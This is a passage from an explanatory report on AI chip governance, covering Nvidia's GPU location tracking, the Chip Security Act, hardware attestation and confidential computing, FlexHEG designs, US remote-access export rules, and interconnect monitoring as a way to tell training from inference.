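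How the service locates chips is less clear. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* cites a Reuters report, published around the launch, that the software times communication between customers' systems and Nvidia's servers. Nvidia had not then confirmed that the software could locate a chip. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* says the service is about as accurate as looking up an internet address, which usually identifies the right country but often not the right city. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) also says the service relies on readings from servers and on communication delays.

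*Usage*, Nvidia's customer guide to the software, describes a simpler way to record location. The dashboard groups servers into "compute zones", each of which stands for a physical or cloud location. The zone is an optional label that the operator enters when enrolling a server and can later change or delete. The label is the operator's own claim, and it becomes evidence of location only when someone compares it with a measurement that the operator does not control.

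The operator could also withhold a lot of information. Nvidia's *Configuration*, a second guide from the period when the service was voluntary, lists separate settings for the inventory, the cryptographic check, performance readings, error records and information about the machine. All are on by default, but the operator can turn off any of them or withdraw a server from the service, after which the agent sends nothing. By default, the inventory updates every hour and the cryptographic check runs once a day, so a chip could be gone for most of a day before it missed a check.

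These choices make sense in a maintenance tool, but they became a problem on 30 November 2026, when Nvidia announced that it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds (cloud companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* that the records feed audits by BIS. Nvidia has also tied official partner status in Southeast Asia to joining a monitoring programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

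Nvidia has leverage over these companies because they want to keep buying its chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a US server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would adopt the tool if doing so helped its customers get approval for GPUs. He also worried that the new US rules as a whole could slow business with honest customers.

Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not given a start date, listed the chips covered or explained what happens to a company that refuses. It is also unclear whether operators may still turn off parts of the reporting. If they may, an auditor will have trouble telling a chip that has been removed from the building from one whose owner changed a setting. Nvidia could remove much of the doubt by preventing companies under the requirement from changing the settings and asking for an explanation whenever a chip stops reporting.

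The other weakness is limited coverage. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service now monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, but Megaspeed alone has reportedly bought over 136,000, and Epoch AI's estimate of all frontier AI chips, including those of other makers, is about 200 times the number monitored. Companies that divert chips also have good reason not to sign up for a voluntary service. The new requirement should help with this, but buyers in China who get their chips from smugglers are not Nvidia's customers and will not install the agent.

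### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make location checks a legal requirement, and said that the necessary technology already existed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended version in March 2026. Under the bill's main provision, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad within a year of enactment. The mechanism would have to allow, "to the maximum extent practicable", reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

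The bill would let the Commerce Department choose the mechanism, which need not be pinging. The definition includes software, changes to the chip and physical measures, and the bill lists periodic on-site audits as one example. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced and that the deadlines are too long. The complaint about audits seems right, because the alleged fraud with replica servers depended heavily on having time to prepare.

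At the start of December 2026, the Act was not law. Negotiators were considering adding it and two other chip-security bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, and Rehman expected the final text that month. Congress nearly always passes the defence bill, so a bill added to it would probably become law. The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that this route inhibits debate on the proposal.

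Support for the Act crosses party lines. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, is a cosponsor. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, calls the Act a practical way to find out where advanced chips go.

The chip industry doubts the method would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives were more confident in private. He told MIT Technology Review that they never put anything in writing, but that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this.

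Foster's account is second-hand, but Nvidia now requires its foreign customers to use a location tool, which makes it harder for the company to argue that no such tool is possible. The industry is still right to question reliability. A tool that usually identifies the right country is useful for finding suspicious chips, but it may not provide "reliable verification" near a border or against a determined smuggler. Supporters reply that location checks don't have to be perfect. AI Frontiers describes them as an additional layer of defence that gives officials an early signal and raises the smuggler's risk of getting caught.

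### Backdoors and kill switches

The sharpest dispute is about security. A *backdoor* is a hidden way into a device, and a *kill switch* lets someone disable it remotely. Nvidia's position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It fears losing sales if foreign customers come to believe that the US government can access or disable their chips.

China's internet regulator raised this suspicion in July 2025, when it summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions. Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location* notes that Nvidia has denied Chinese allegations of backdoors, kill switches or spyware. When Nvidia announced its monitoring service that December, it again said that its GPUs contained no tracking hardware, kill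 switches or backdoors. The service runs as separate software that customers can inspect, so Nvidia can offer location checks while still making that claim.

*The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's defence of the bill, replies that the Act "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms. But the clause it quotes only bars anyone from reading the Act as *requiring* mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The government therefore could not use the Act to demand a kill switch, but the clause as quoted would not stop a company from building one.

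The supporters have the better case on the technical question. A chip that answers a challenge reveals its identity and how long it took to reply. It does not have to accept commands, expose its memory or report what it is computing. IAPS stresses that such a system lets owners make checkable claims about a chip's approximate location without giving anyone the power to monitor them invasively.

One worry is that any function that answers outside messages adds code, which may contain mistakes that an attacker could exploit. Public code and independent testing would reduce this risk but not eliminate it. Another worry is that location checks could later be used to restrict chips. IAPS itself mentions that regulators could one day pair the checks with "region locking", which disables or slows a chip whose location they can't confirm. That would be a kill switch in the ordinary sense. The current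 bill does not require one, so critics who warn about it are objecting to what a future Congress might add once the location check exists.

### A known address with an unknown user

Even a perfect location check would leave out much of what regulators want to know, such as who controls a chip and what it is used for. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore. It might run cloud services for an American company, or it might be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would give the same signed reply after the same delay in both cases.

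A customer in Shenzhen can likewise rent time on servers in Malaysia while every chip stays where its export licence requires. The US rule on remote use addresses this, but enforcing it means identifying the customer from contracts, payment records and account data.

Timing also doesn't show what a chip is working on, since the chip can sign a challenge whatever else it is doing. Fleet Intelligence records utilisation, so it can distinguish an idle chip from a busy one. But utilisation could be 90% whether the chip is helping a hospital read scans or training a model for a customer excluded by the export rules.

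## Having the chip report on itself

Besides signing a random number, many AI chips can sign a statement about their own hardware, software and settings, and a verifier can check that statement from anywhere. This is the full form of *attestation*, and most proposals for learning what a chip is doing without opening the server depend on it.

### How attestation works

Nvidia documents its method only in outline. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed it on an H100, partly by intercepting messages between the chip and its software. It has five steps:

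1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret identity key into the chip, where only an internal security processor can read it. Nvidia also signs a certificate which states that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU.
2. When the chip starts, permanent code inside it checks Nvidia's signature on the first piece of firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. That firmware checks the next piece before running it, and so on. Engineers call this *secure boot*.
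3. The chip takes a hash, or fingerprint, of its firmware, which engineers call a *measurement*. The chip combines measurements with its built-in secret to derive a second key for signing reports, so different firmware leads to a different key.
4. On request, the chip sends a signed report with 64 records, each containing the hash of one component or setting, along with the versions of its firmware and driver.
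5. The verifier follows the chain of certificates from the chip up to Nvidia's root certificate and asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of them. It then checks the signature and compares the hashes with reference values that Nvidia publishes for those versions.

As in a timing check, each request should contain a new random number, so that the operator can't answer with an old report.

Nvidia already sells data-centre GPUs, network cards and switch chips with this function. According to Nvidia, a valid report confirms that the GPU is genuine, its firmware is authentic and it is running in a secure mode. An inspector in a warehouse of suspected replicas could request a report from each machine and check the identity in it against a chip registry.

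*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that a valid report contains nothing about where the machine is. According to a reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, the check covers the GPU's firmware but not, directly, the driver through which the server's operating system controls the GPU. A valid report also does not rule out forbidden training, since a genuine chip with perfect firmware can still train a forbidden model.

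A failed check doesn't prove tampering either. Nvidia can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel in some Hopper GPUs to keep them usable. This repair changes the chip's measurements, and Nvidia warns that older drivers then report a mismatch even if nobody has tampered with the machine.

### Sealing off a workload

To learn what software is running, a verifier needs *confidential computing*, which isolates a workload so that the server's owner can run it but not read or change it. Cloud customers wanted this so they would not have to trust the cloud company with their data.

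The workload runs in a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the server's operator never holds. Intel and AMD sell processors that can do this, and Nvidia extended it to GPUs with the Hopper generation. These GPUs encrypt the data they exchange with the processor and block the operator's software from the protected part of their memory.

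Encryption alone gives a distant customer no evidence of how their workload is being run. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical primer, notes that without attestation an attacker could run the workload unencrypted while claiming it was encrypted, or replace it with a different program. The processor therefore measures the software as it loads and signs the result.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that uses such reports on computers belonging to strangers. The software arrives on an encrypted disk. A remote server releases the key only if the machine's measurements match the expected ones, so a machine with altered start-up software cannot open the disk. Each machine must then produce a new report roughly every 72 minutes, because a report covers only the machine's state at the time of signing.

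A matching hash identifies a program to an outside verifier only if the verifier already has the program and has read it. Even then, the same training program can produce many different models from different data. The AMD primer describes a way around this, in which the software inside the sealed machine adds its own data to the signed report. A training program could add hashes of the training data and the finished weights. This works only if the program adds the right hashes, which the verifier can check by reading the code.

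Confidential computing also hinders monitoring, because it was built to keep cloud companies from seeing inside the machines they rent out, which leaves them knowing less about what their customers do. The net effect on transparency depends on who receives the attestation reports and whether the rules require them.

The slowdown from confidential computing used to be a reason not to use it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same jobs with and without the protection on one server with eight B200 GPUs. Well-configured inference lost about 1–3% of its throughput, training on all eight GPUs lost 10–13%, and poorly configured software lost 30–40%. The arithmetic inside the GPU barely slowed. The whole slowdown in training came from encrypting the data that the GPUs exchange.

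At a 10% loss of speed, a 90-day training run would take 100 days. A company might accept that delay under a treaty but probably wouldn't volunteer for it. The 10% figure may be too low for a frontier model, because Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers. They measured how much the protection slows computation but did not test whether it is secure.

Nvidia says its newest product, the Vera Rubin rack, extends confidential computing across all 72 of the rack's GPUs. The rack is ramping into full production. A site with 10,000 such chips would have about 139 racks, so a large training run would still cross many boundaries between racks. Nvidia engineers presented a method for attesting several machines at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026), and said it was a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system. They also discussed how attestation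 is used in Fleet Intelligence.

### Testing a model that nobody hands over

Confidential computing can also let two parties use their secrets together without revealing them to each other. A developer doesn't want to give a government its weights, and a government doesn't want to give the developer its safety tests, because the developer could then train the model to pass them. Baker and colleagues describe how both could send their encrypted secrets to a sealed machine that runs a single program they have each inspected. The program tests the model and releases a signed result.

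The developer might worry that the secret tests are designed to extract the model. Limiting the output to "pass" or "fail" means the tests can reveal very little of it, and the agreed program can also block them from reading individual weights. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, has piloted such confidential evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software.

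Baker and colleagues would go further and have chips sign *workload certificates*. One certificate might state that a model was produced from particular code and data, and another that a model produced a particular text from a particular prompt. Developers have already released a limited version as open-source software. Such certificates could serve subgoals 1A and 1B.

Accounting for everything a known data centre did (2A) is harder. An operator can present authentic certificates for its permitted work and make none for the rest. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which gives it 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days, and its certificates cover 18 million. The chips may have been idle for the other 3.6 million. At the speed and utilisation assumed for the 10,000-chip site above, they could also have performed about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half as many as a large 2024 training run.

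Baker and colleagues suggest closing this gap with a secure boot that the owner cannot turn off, so that the chip runs only system software that certifies every job. This remains a proposal. The software would have to recognise model weights and training data even when the operator has disguised them, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

Another proposal is for chips that stop working unless the verifier regularly confirms their compliance. These could address hidden data centres (2B), where nobody is around to read certificates. But the verifier could also misuse this power to shut down an honest owner's chips. In a milder version, the owner approves its own chips' requests to keep running, and the verifier can see each approval but not block it.

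### FlexHEG

Zero-knowledge proofs are mathematical methods that can show, without special hardware, that a computation was done correctly, and they do so without revealing its contents. In an argument for hardware published by IFP, a think tank, these methods are described as "egregiously expensive" for AI.

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose having a second processor do the reporting. Their *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* (FlexHEG) would seal one or more AI chips in a tamper-proof enclosure with a *guarantee processor*. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could inspect and encrypt them and sign statements about them. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early version of the idea, included checking a computation before it runs, for example to determine the maximum number of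 operations it could need.

The guarantee processors could also work together. Suppose 10,000 of them each count the operations on their own chips during a training run. They exchange the counts in encrypted form, add them up and sign a single statement that the run used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The verifier doesn't learn the exact total or anything about the model.

If someone broke into the enclosure, a circuit would erase the secrets inside, including the signing key, so the device could no longer sign anything. The owner could also choose a version that permanently disables the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues want to keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

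FlexHEG could enforce rules as well as report, for example by blocking training above a certain size. The owner alone or a group of states would set those rules, depending on the agreement. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip might stop working unless it installs a firmware update about every three months. Whoever signs the updates could then shut down the chips by withholding one, which is close to the kill switch that Nvidia and the Chinese government both object to. Requiring several rival states to sign each update would make abuse harder. A version that only reports would avoid the problem.

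FlexHEG is a design, and Petrie and colleagues expect that very high physical security could take several years to achieve. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) therefore considers retrofitted hardware and firmware or software changes as well as new chips. An early version could combine existing confidential computing with a custom network card that acts as the guarantee processor for a whole server. Locks, seals, sensors and cameras would stand in for the tamper-proof enclosure.

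Even a finished FlexHEG would monitor only the computation. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an AI system that searches a program for security flaws. The chip performs the same work whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

### Whom the verifier has to trust

All of these reports depend on the hardware that signs them. The verifier has to trust the company that designed the chip, the factory that made it, whoever keeps the signing keys, and the physical protection of the chip in the prover's building.

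The design of Nvidia's GPU confidential computing is largely closed to outsiders. Gu and colleagues found that most of its components exist only inside the chip or as programs without readable source code. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a general reference document for attestation, distinguishes the party that checks the evidence from the party that relies on the result. In practice, Nvidia often checks the evidence from its own chips. Intel's competing verification service checks the evidence from Intel processors but forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia.

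That arrangement suits a US export official reasonably well, since Nvidia is subject to US law. It suits a Chinese inspector of an American data centre much less, and an American inspector would have the same problem with Huawei chips. Nvidia's service also collects internet addresses and each GPU's unique identity, which a state might not want to share with a foreign company.

The factory is a separate risk. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that most chip designers own no factories and rely on foreign ones, and lists counterfeits and malicious circuits among the dangers. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines the available countermeasures from design through manufacturing and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. Cankaya and colleagues take this conclusion to apply to a highly capable adversary, such as a state, and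 add that nobody could patch flaws of this kind once the chips are in use.

Nvidia describes a key hierarchy for its switches in which the company holds the root key and separate authorities at the manufacturing facilities certify each device. An attestation is only as reliable as the security at Nvidia and at each facility, because a certificate from a compromised authority looks the same as a legitimate one.

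Physical protection is probably the weakest point. Researchers with physical access have broken commercial trusted hardware. Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's design does not try to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. That is sensible when the customer mainly fears a cloud company's staff or its other tenants, but under a treaty the possible attacker is the owner of the building, who has the chip for years and may have the resources of a national laboratory.

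Baker and colleagues doubt that current or next-generation AI chips are secure enough for this. Chipmakers compete on speed and release dates, and security can make chips slower and delay their release. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired, so the chips may have to be replaced. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. But sustained effort does seem to improve security. People routinely bypassed secure boot on iPhones in the early and mid-2010s, but by 2024 the publicly known methods worked only on phones that hadn't been updated in several years.

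### Guarding, opening and duplicating the hardware

Guarding the chips is the most practical response because it doesn't require new ones. In his talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne proposed extending attestation from single devices to a whole data centre, with access controls and tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could check. He said that much of the technology already exists as a patchwork, but that governments can't require it or write agreements about it until there are precise standards.

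Seals and enclosures can either leave traces of tampering or respond to it at once by erasing secrets. A seal that only leaves traces works if somebody checks it, so it needs random inspections, and the sampling formula for opening servers also applies to these. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) found limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice and described it as an open question whether it could suit AI chips at a reasonable price.

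Open designs would reduce the need to trust the designer. Petrie and colleagues suggest building the guarantee processor from existing open-source security designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. Experts from each side could then read the plans and question anything they couldn't explain. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes mathematically proving that the most critical software behaves correctly under attack, though proving this for every component would probably be infeasible.

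An open design does not show what the factory made, so the verifier would also have to take apart a random sample of finished devices and compare them with the design. This is more realistic for a small, simple guarantee processor than for an AI chip, which is a good argument for keeping the two separate. A flawed guarantee processor would also be much cheaper to replace than a flawed AI chip.

Using devices from different suppliers limits the damage any one bad supplier can do. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) recommends several security blocks with different designs and cryptographic methods. Suppose a state has a 10% chance of corrupting any one device without being noticed. With two unrelated devices, its chance of corrupting both is 1%. If both come from the same factory, the chance may be close to 10%. The suppliers therefore have to be independent, which is difficult when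 TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. A simple monitoring device, however, could use an older process from another manufacturer. Cankaya and colleagues avoid needing a chip that both sides trust.

Ilhan and colleagues favour combining such layers, with the strictest checks for the most critical chips and neutral third parties doing the checking. None of this is ready for use between rivals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an audit framework whose highest level combines hardware attestation with short-notice inspections and destructive tests of sample chips. The framework's designers called that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible", though physical inspection on its own is available now.

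## Checking who uses chips over the network

A company can get around a rule about where chips are located by renting chips in another country, and a location check won't detect this because the chips never move. The company opens an account with a cloud provider, sends its programs and data to the servers abroad, and downloads the results.

For years, US export law did not restrict the remote use of chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (the law firm Wiley, 2026) traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that its export regulations did not cover computing capacity provided through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. An export meant shipping hardware abroad or handing over software, and someone using a distant machine received neither.

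The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes cloud access as "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't import the chips. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* estimates that if Chinese companies rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, as reports suggest, renting raises China's access to advanced AI compute by about 60%. That implies China has about 1.1 million H100 equivalents from all other sources.

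### What a cloud provider can see

A provider needs some information about its customers, at least for billing. Its ordinary records show who opened the account, who pays, how many chips the customer reserved and for how many hours, and how much data went in and out. The provider can collect all of this without reading the customer's data.

If a customer reserves 4,000 H100s for 60 days, the bill covers 5.76 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, that comes to about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a sixtieth of Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4. The maximum, at 100% utilisation, is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider can work this out from the invoice, but it needs other evidence, such as the traffic between the chips, to tell training from inference.

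The records are more useful in combination. A provider would have reason to question a trading firm with a dozen employees that rents 4,000 chips, or a customer whose bills are paid by an unrelated company in another country. Network volume is weaker evidence. Encryption hides the content of a customer's uploads but not their size, so a provider might notice 60 terabytes arriving in the first week and very little afterwards. That pattern would fit someone loading training data, or a film studio loading footage. The internet addresses at the other end of the connection suggest a country, but traffic can pass through a third country.

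How much a provider sees also depends on what it sells. Some customers rent bare machines and install everything themselves (*infrastructure as a service*). Others use a managed platform (*platform as a service*), where the provider runs much of the software and may have logs of each training job. Confidential computing reduces what the provider can see in either case. If the customer is a cloud company that rents the chips to others, the provider may have records of that company but not of its customers.

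### Know your customer

*Know-your-customer* (KYC) checks for compute are based on the requirement that banks identify their customers before moving money for them. A careful provider would collect the customer's registration documents, trace its ownership to the ultimate parent company, and check the names against government lists of restricted parties. It would also ask what the chips are for and confirm that the payer is the customer. It would repeat these checks when the ownership changes or the customer suddenly wants many more chips.

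US officials first wanted such checks because of hackers who rented American servers. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. Commerce published a proposal in January 2024 that also covered AI. It would have required providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

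A year later, the Biden administration tried a much broader approach. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have sorted countries into tiers with different licensing terms for chips and controlled the weights of some advanced models. Industry and several allies protested. In May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster says companies have since been unsure which parts of the earlier guidance still apply.

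### The rule of November 2026

The new rule regulates the chips and mostly does not regulate the rental, so BIS could issue it without abandoning its 2009 opinion. Wiley thinks the rule narrows that opinion considerably but does not entirely overturn it.

Anyone who exports an advanced AI chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country now needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that it will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in Macau or Country Group D:5. A company counts as based there if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. D:5 lists the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. "Significant" means more than 12 million in aggregate total processing performance (TPP), at one data centre or across linked ones. Data centres are linked if their operators have networked them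 to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

Much depends on the word "knowledge", which in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer knowledge when a seller deliberately ignores the signs. A seller must ask whether a buyer will serve Chinese customers and can't safely ignore a business plan that depends on them, but it doesn't have to prove that the buyer will never serve one. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the rule's requirement for "robust due diligence", which extends to direct and indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries.

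Morrison Foerster explains that if an operator buys chips for local customers and later uses them to serve Chinese companies above the threshold, the change of use also needs a licence, even if the chips have changed hands in the meantime. Building the chips into a foreign-made product does not remove this requirement, because the usual exemption for small amounts of American content doesn't apply.

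Data centres that already served such customers when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This wording suggests that BIS expects operators to comply mainly because they need more chips. Shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day allowance if they meet certain conditions.

BIS also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. It considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). A Malaysian cloud company in Johor must therefore apply for a licence that an American competitor there can avoid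 by filing these reports.

Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt from the remote-access control. This exemption is hard to check because the provider has to establish what the chips are doing, and its billing records don't contain that information. Nearly everything else in the rule depends on who the customer is and how many chips it uses.

### How many chips the threshold allows

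An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Dividing the threshold by this figure gives the number of chips:

**12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758**

At most 757 H100s stay below the threshold, enough to fill 94 servers of eight. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so only 333 of those fit. These are small numbers for the industry. The 670,000 H100 equivalents that Chinese companies reportedly rent would be nearly 900 times the limit for one data centre.

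At 40% utilisation, 757 H100s could perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. At that rate, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take more than 50 years. The threshold therefore allows a good deal of ordinary business and research, while frontier training at any one site would be far too slow to be practical.

TPP measures speed, though, so a limit on it doesn't depend on how long a customer uses the chips. A customer who used 800 H100s for one hour would exceed the threshold with roughly one eight-thousandth of the computation that 757 chips could do in a year. A limit on total operations would follow the risk more closely, but BIS would need reliable usage records from every operator, which is harder than counting reserved chips.

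It is also unclear whether chips rented by different companies count together towards the limit. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s in the same building. Their combined TPP is 15.8 million, which is over the limit, but each company's is only about 1.6 million. Morrison Foerster writes of compute provided to "companies", while Wiley writes of "an entity". Morrison Foerster names the threshold and how to add up the chips as key issues for industry to raise in public comments, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027.

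### Where customer checks fail

Ownership is the hardest thing to establish. If a Singaporean firm belongs to a holding company elsewhere that is owned by a company in Shenzhen, the rule covers the firm, but the provider has to trace every owner in between. Many countries don't publish who owns private companies, and a customer's own documents may omit an owner. The test can also be hard to apply when nobody is hiding anything. A start-up with Chinese founders that has moved its headquarters to Singapore falls outside the rule if the move was real, and the provider has to judge whether it was.

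A customer may also use several providers, each of which sees only its own share. The threshold applies to one data centre or to linked ones, so unconnected providers have no duty to add up what they each supply. Only an authority that received reports from all of them could do that. This gap matters more for work that splits easily into separate jobs than for a single large training run, which needs fast connections between its chips.

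Much of the evidence comes from the operators, who earn money from the customers they are supposed to screen. An auditor who samples customer files may find a badly checked customer but won't find one that has no file. Comparing the files with the hardware would help. If a site has 10,000 H100s and its customer files account for 8,500, the other 1,500 must be idle, used by the operator, or rented to an undeclared customer. Together, those 1,500 chips have almost twice the TPP the rule allows without a licence, so the auditor has good reason to ask for power readings and utilisation logs.

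BIS can put some pressure on other governments to help. According to Stan, Commerce will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and could respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or entries on the Entity List, its register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods. These threats may persuade a government to investigate a suspicious data centre, but BIS would still lack the staff to read the customer files.

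### The government's case and its critics

BIS (2026) justifies the rule in its press release by saying that it brings remote access into line with the existing controls on shipping chips. This argument is strong, because a government with good reason to keep a company from owning a thousand H100s seems to have the same reason to keep it from renting them across a border. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the rule "an important step" in the committee's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

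The way the government made the rule attracted more criticism. BIS says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, and Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment.

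Some companies also object to what the rule implies about the past. Morrison Foerster says that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese customers remotely. If BIS is right, operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions may have been breaking the law. Their complaint is fair, because BIS had told companies for years that it did not regulate this kind of service.

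Lawful customers will bear part of the burden. Wise (2026), writing about a bill with a similar purpose in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expects that providers will need to verify customers and document individual transactions. A large cloud company can spread that work over many clients, but a small one in Thailand or Brazil, which also has to apply for licences, may turn away customers who take too much work to check, including honest ones with complicated ownership. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* says that remote-access legislation would probably hinder foreign adversaries but would also limit AI development in the United States.

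Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, worry about how BIS enforces its rules in general. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* finds that penalties are rising while government training and outreach have slowed. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) likewise describes a department that stresses enforcement and engages less with industry. This approach is poorly suited to a rule that relies on due diligence, because providers that don't know how much checking is enough will either check too little or turn away lawful business. BIS could easily publish examples of acceptable checks, which would also make it harder for careless operators to claim they were confused.

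### Putting the rule on a statutory footing

BIS issued the rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which does not clearly mention cloud services. The licence covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it is also hard to see how the rule would apply to chips that an American cloud company buys and keeps in Virginia.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026, would deal with both problems. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, it would let BIS regulate foreign persons' access, through the internet or a cloud service, to anything its export regulations cover. BIS would not have to use this power, so a later administration could still loosen the rule.

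According to IAPS, the Senate bill is narrower than the House text and covers only infrastructure as a service. It would apply to a Chinese company that rents bare machines to train a model, but not if the company trained on a managed platform. IAPS recommends covering platforms too. The House text appears to go further and include finished software that customers use online, which could give BIS authority over access to American AI models as well as chips. IAPS does not reject this broader authority but wants Congress to limit it carefully.

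Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, introduced a smaller bill, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. It would allow cloud companies to voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Voluntary reports would mostly come from companies that already check their customers, so the bill would supplement compulsory checks but could not replace them.

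Other export controls are closer to becoming law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. The main one would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If it passes, Chinese companies will have more reason to rent those chips abroad, and BIS will depend more on operators to identify their customers.

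## Measuring traffic between chips to tell training from inference

A cloud provider's records can show that a customer rents 4,000 chips, but they usually don't show whether the customer is training a new model or running a finished one. That difference would matter under an agreement that bans large training runs but lets companies keep serving their users. A verifier could look for it by measuring interconnect traffic, because large-scale training moves far more data between servers than inference does.

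### Why training needs constant exchange

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers split each copy across a group of chips, which may include dozens or low hundreds. Chips within a group exchange a lot of data during both training and inference, but training and inference differ in how much data passes between groups.

Developers train a model faster by running many copies of it at once, one per group. Each training step has four parts:

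1. Each copy processes its own share of the training data.
2. It then calculates how each of its weights should change to reduce its errors. These numbers are the *gradients*, and there is one for every weight.
3. The groups exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Every copy applies the average, which makes all the copies identical again, and the next step begins.

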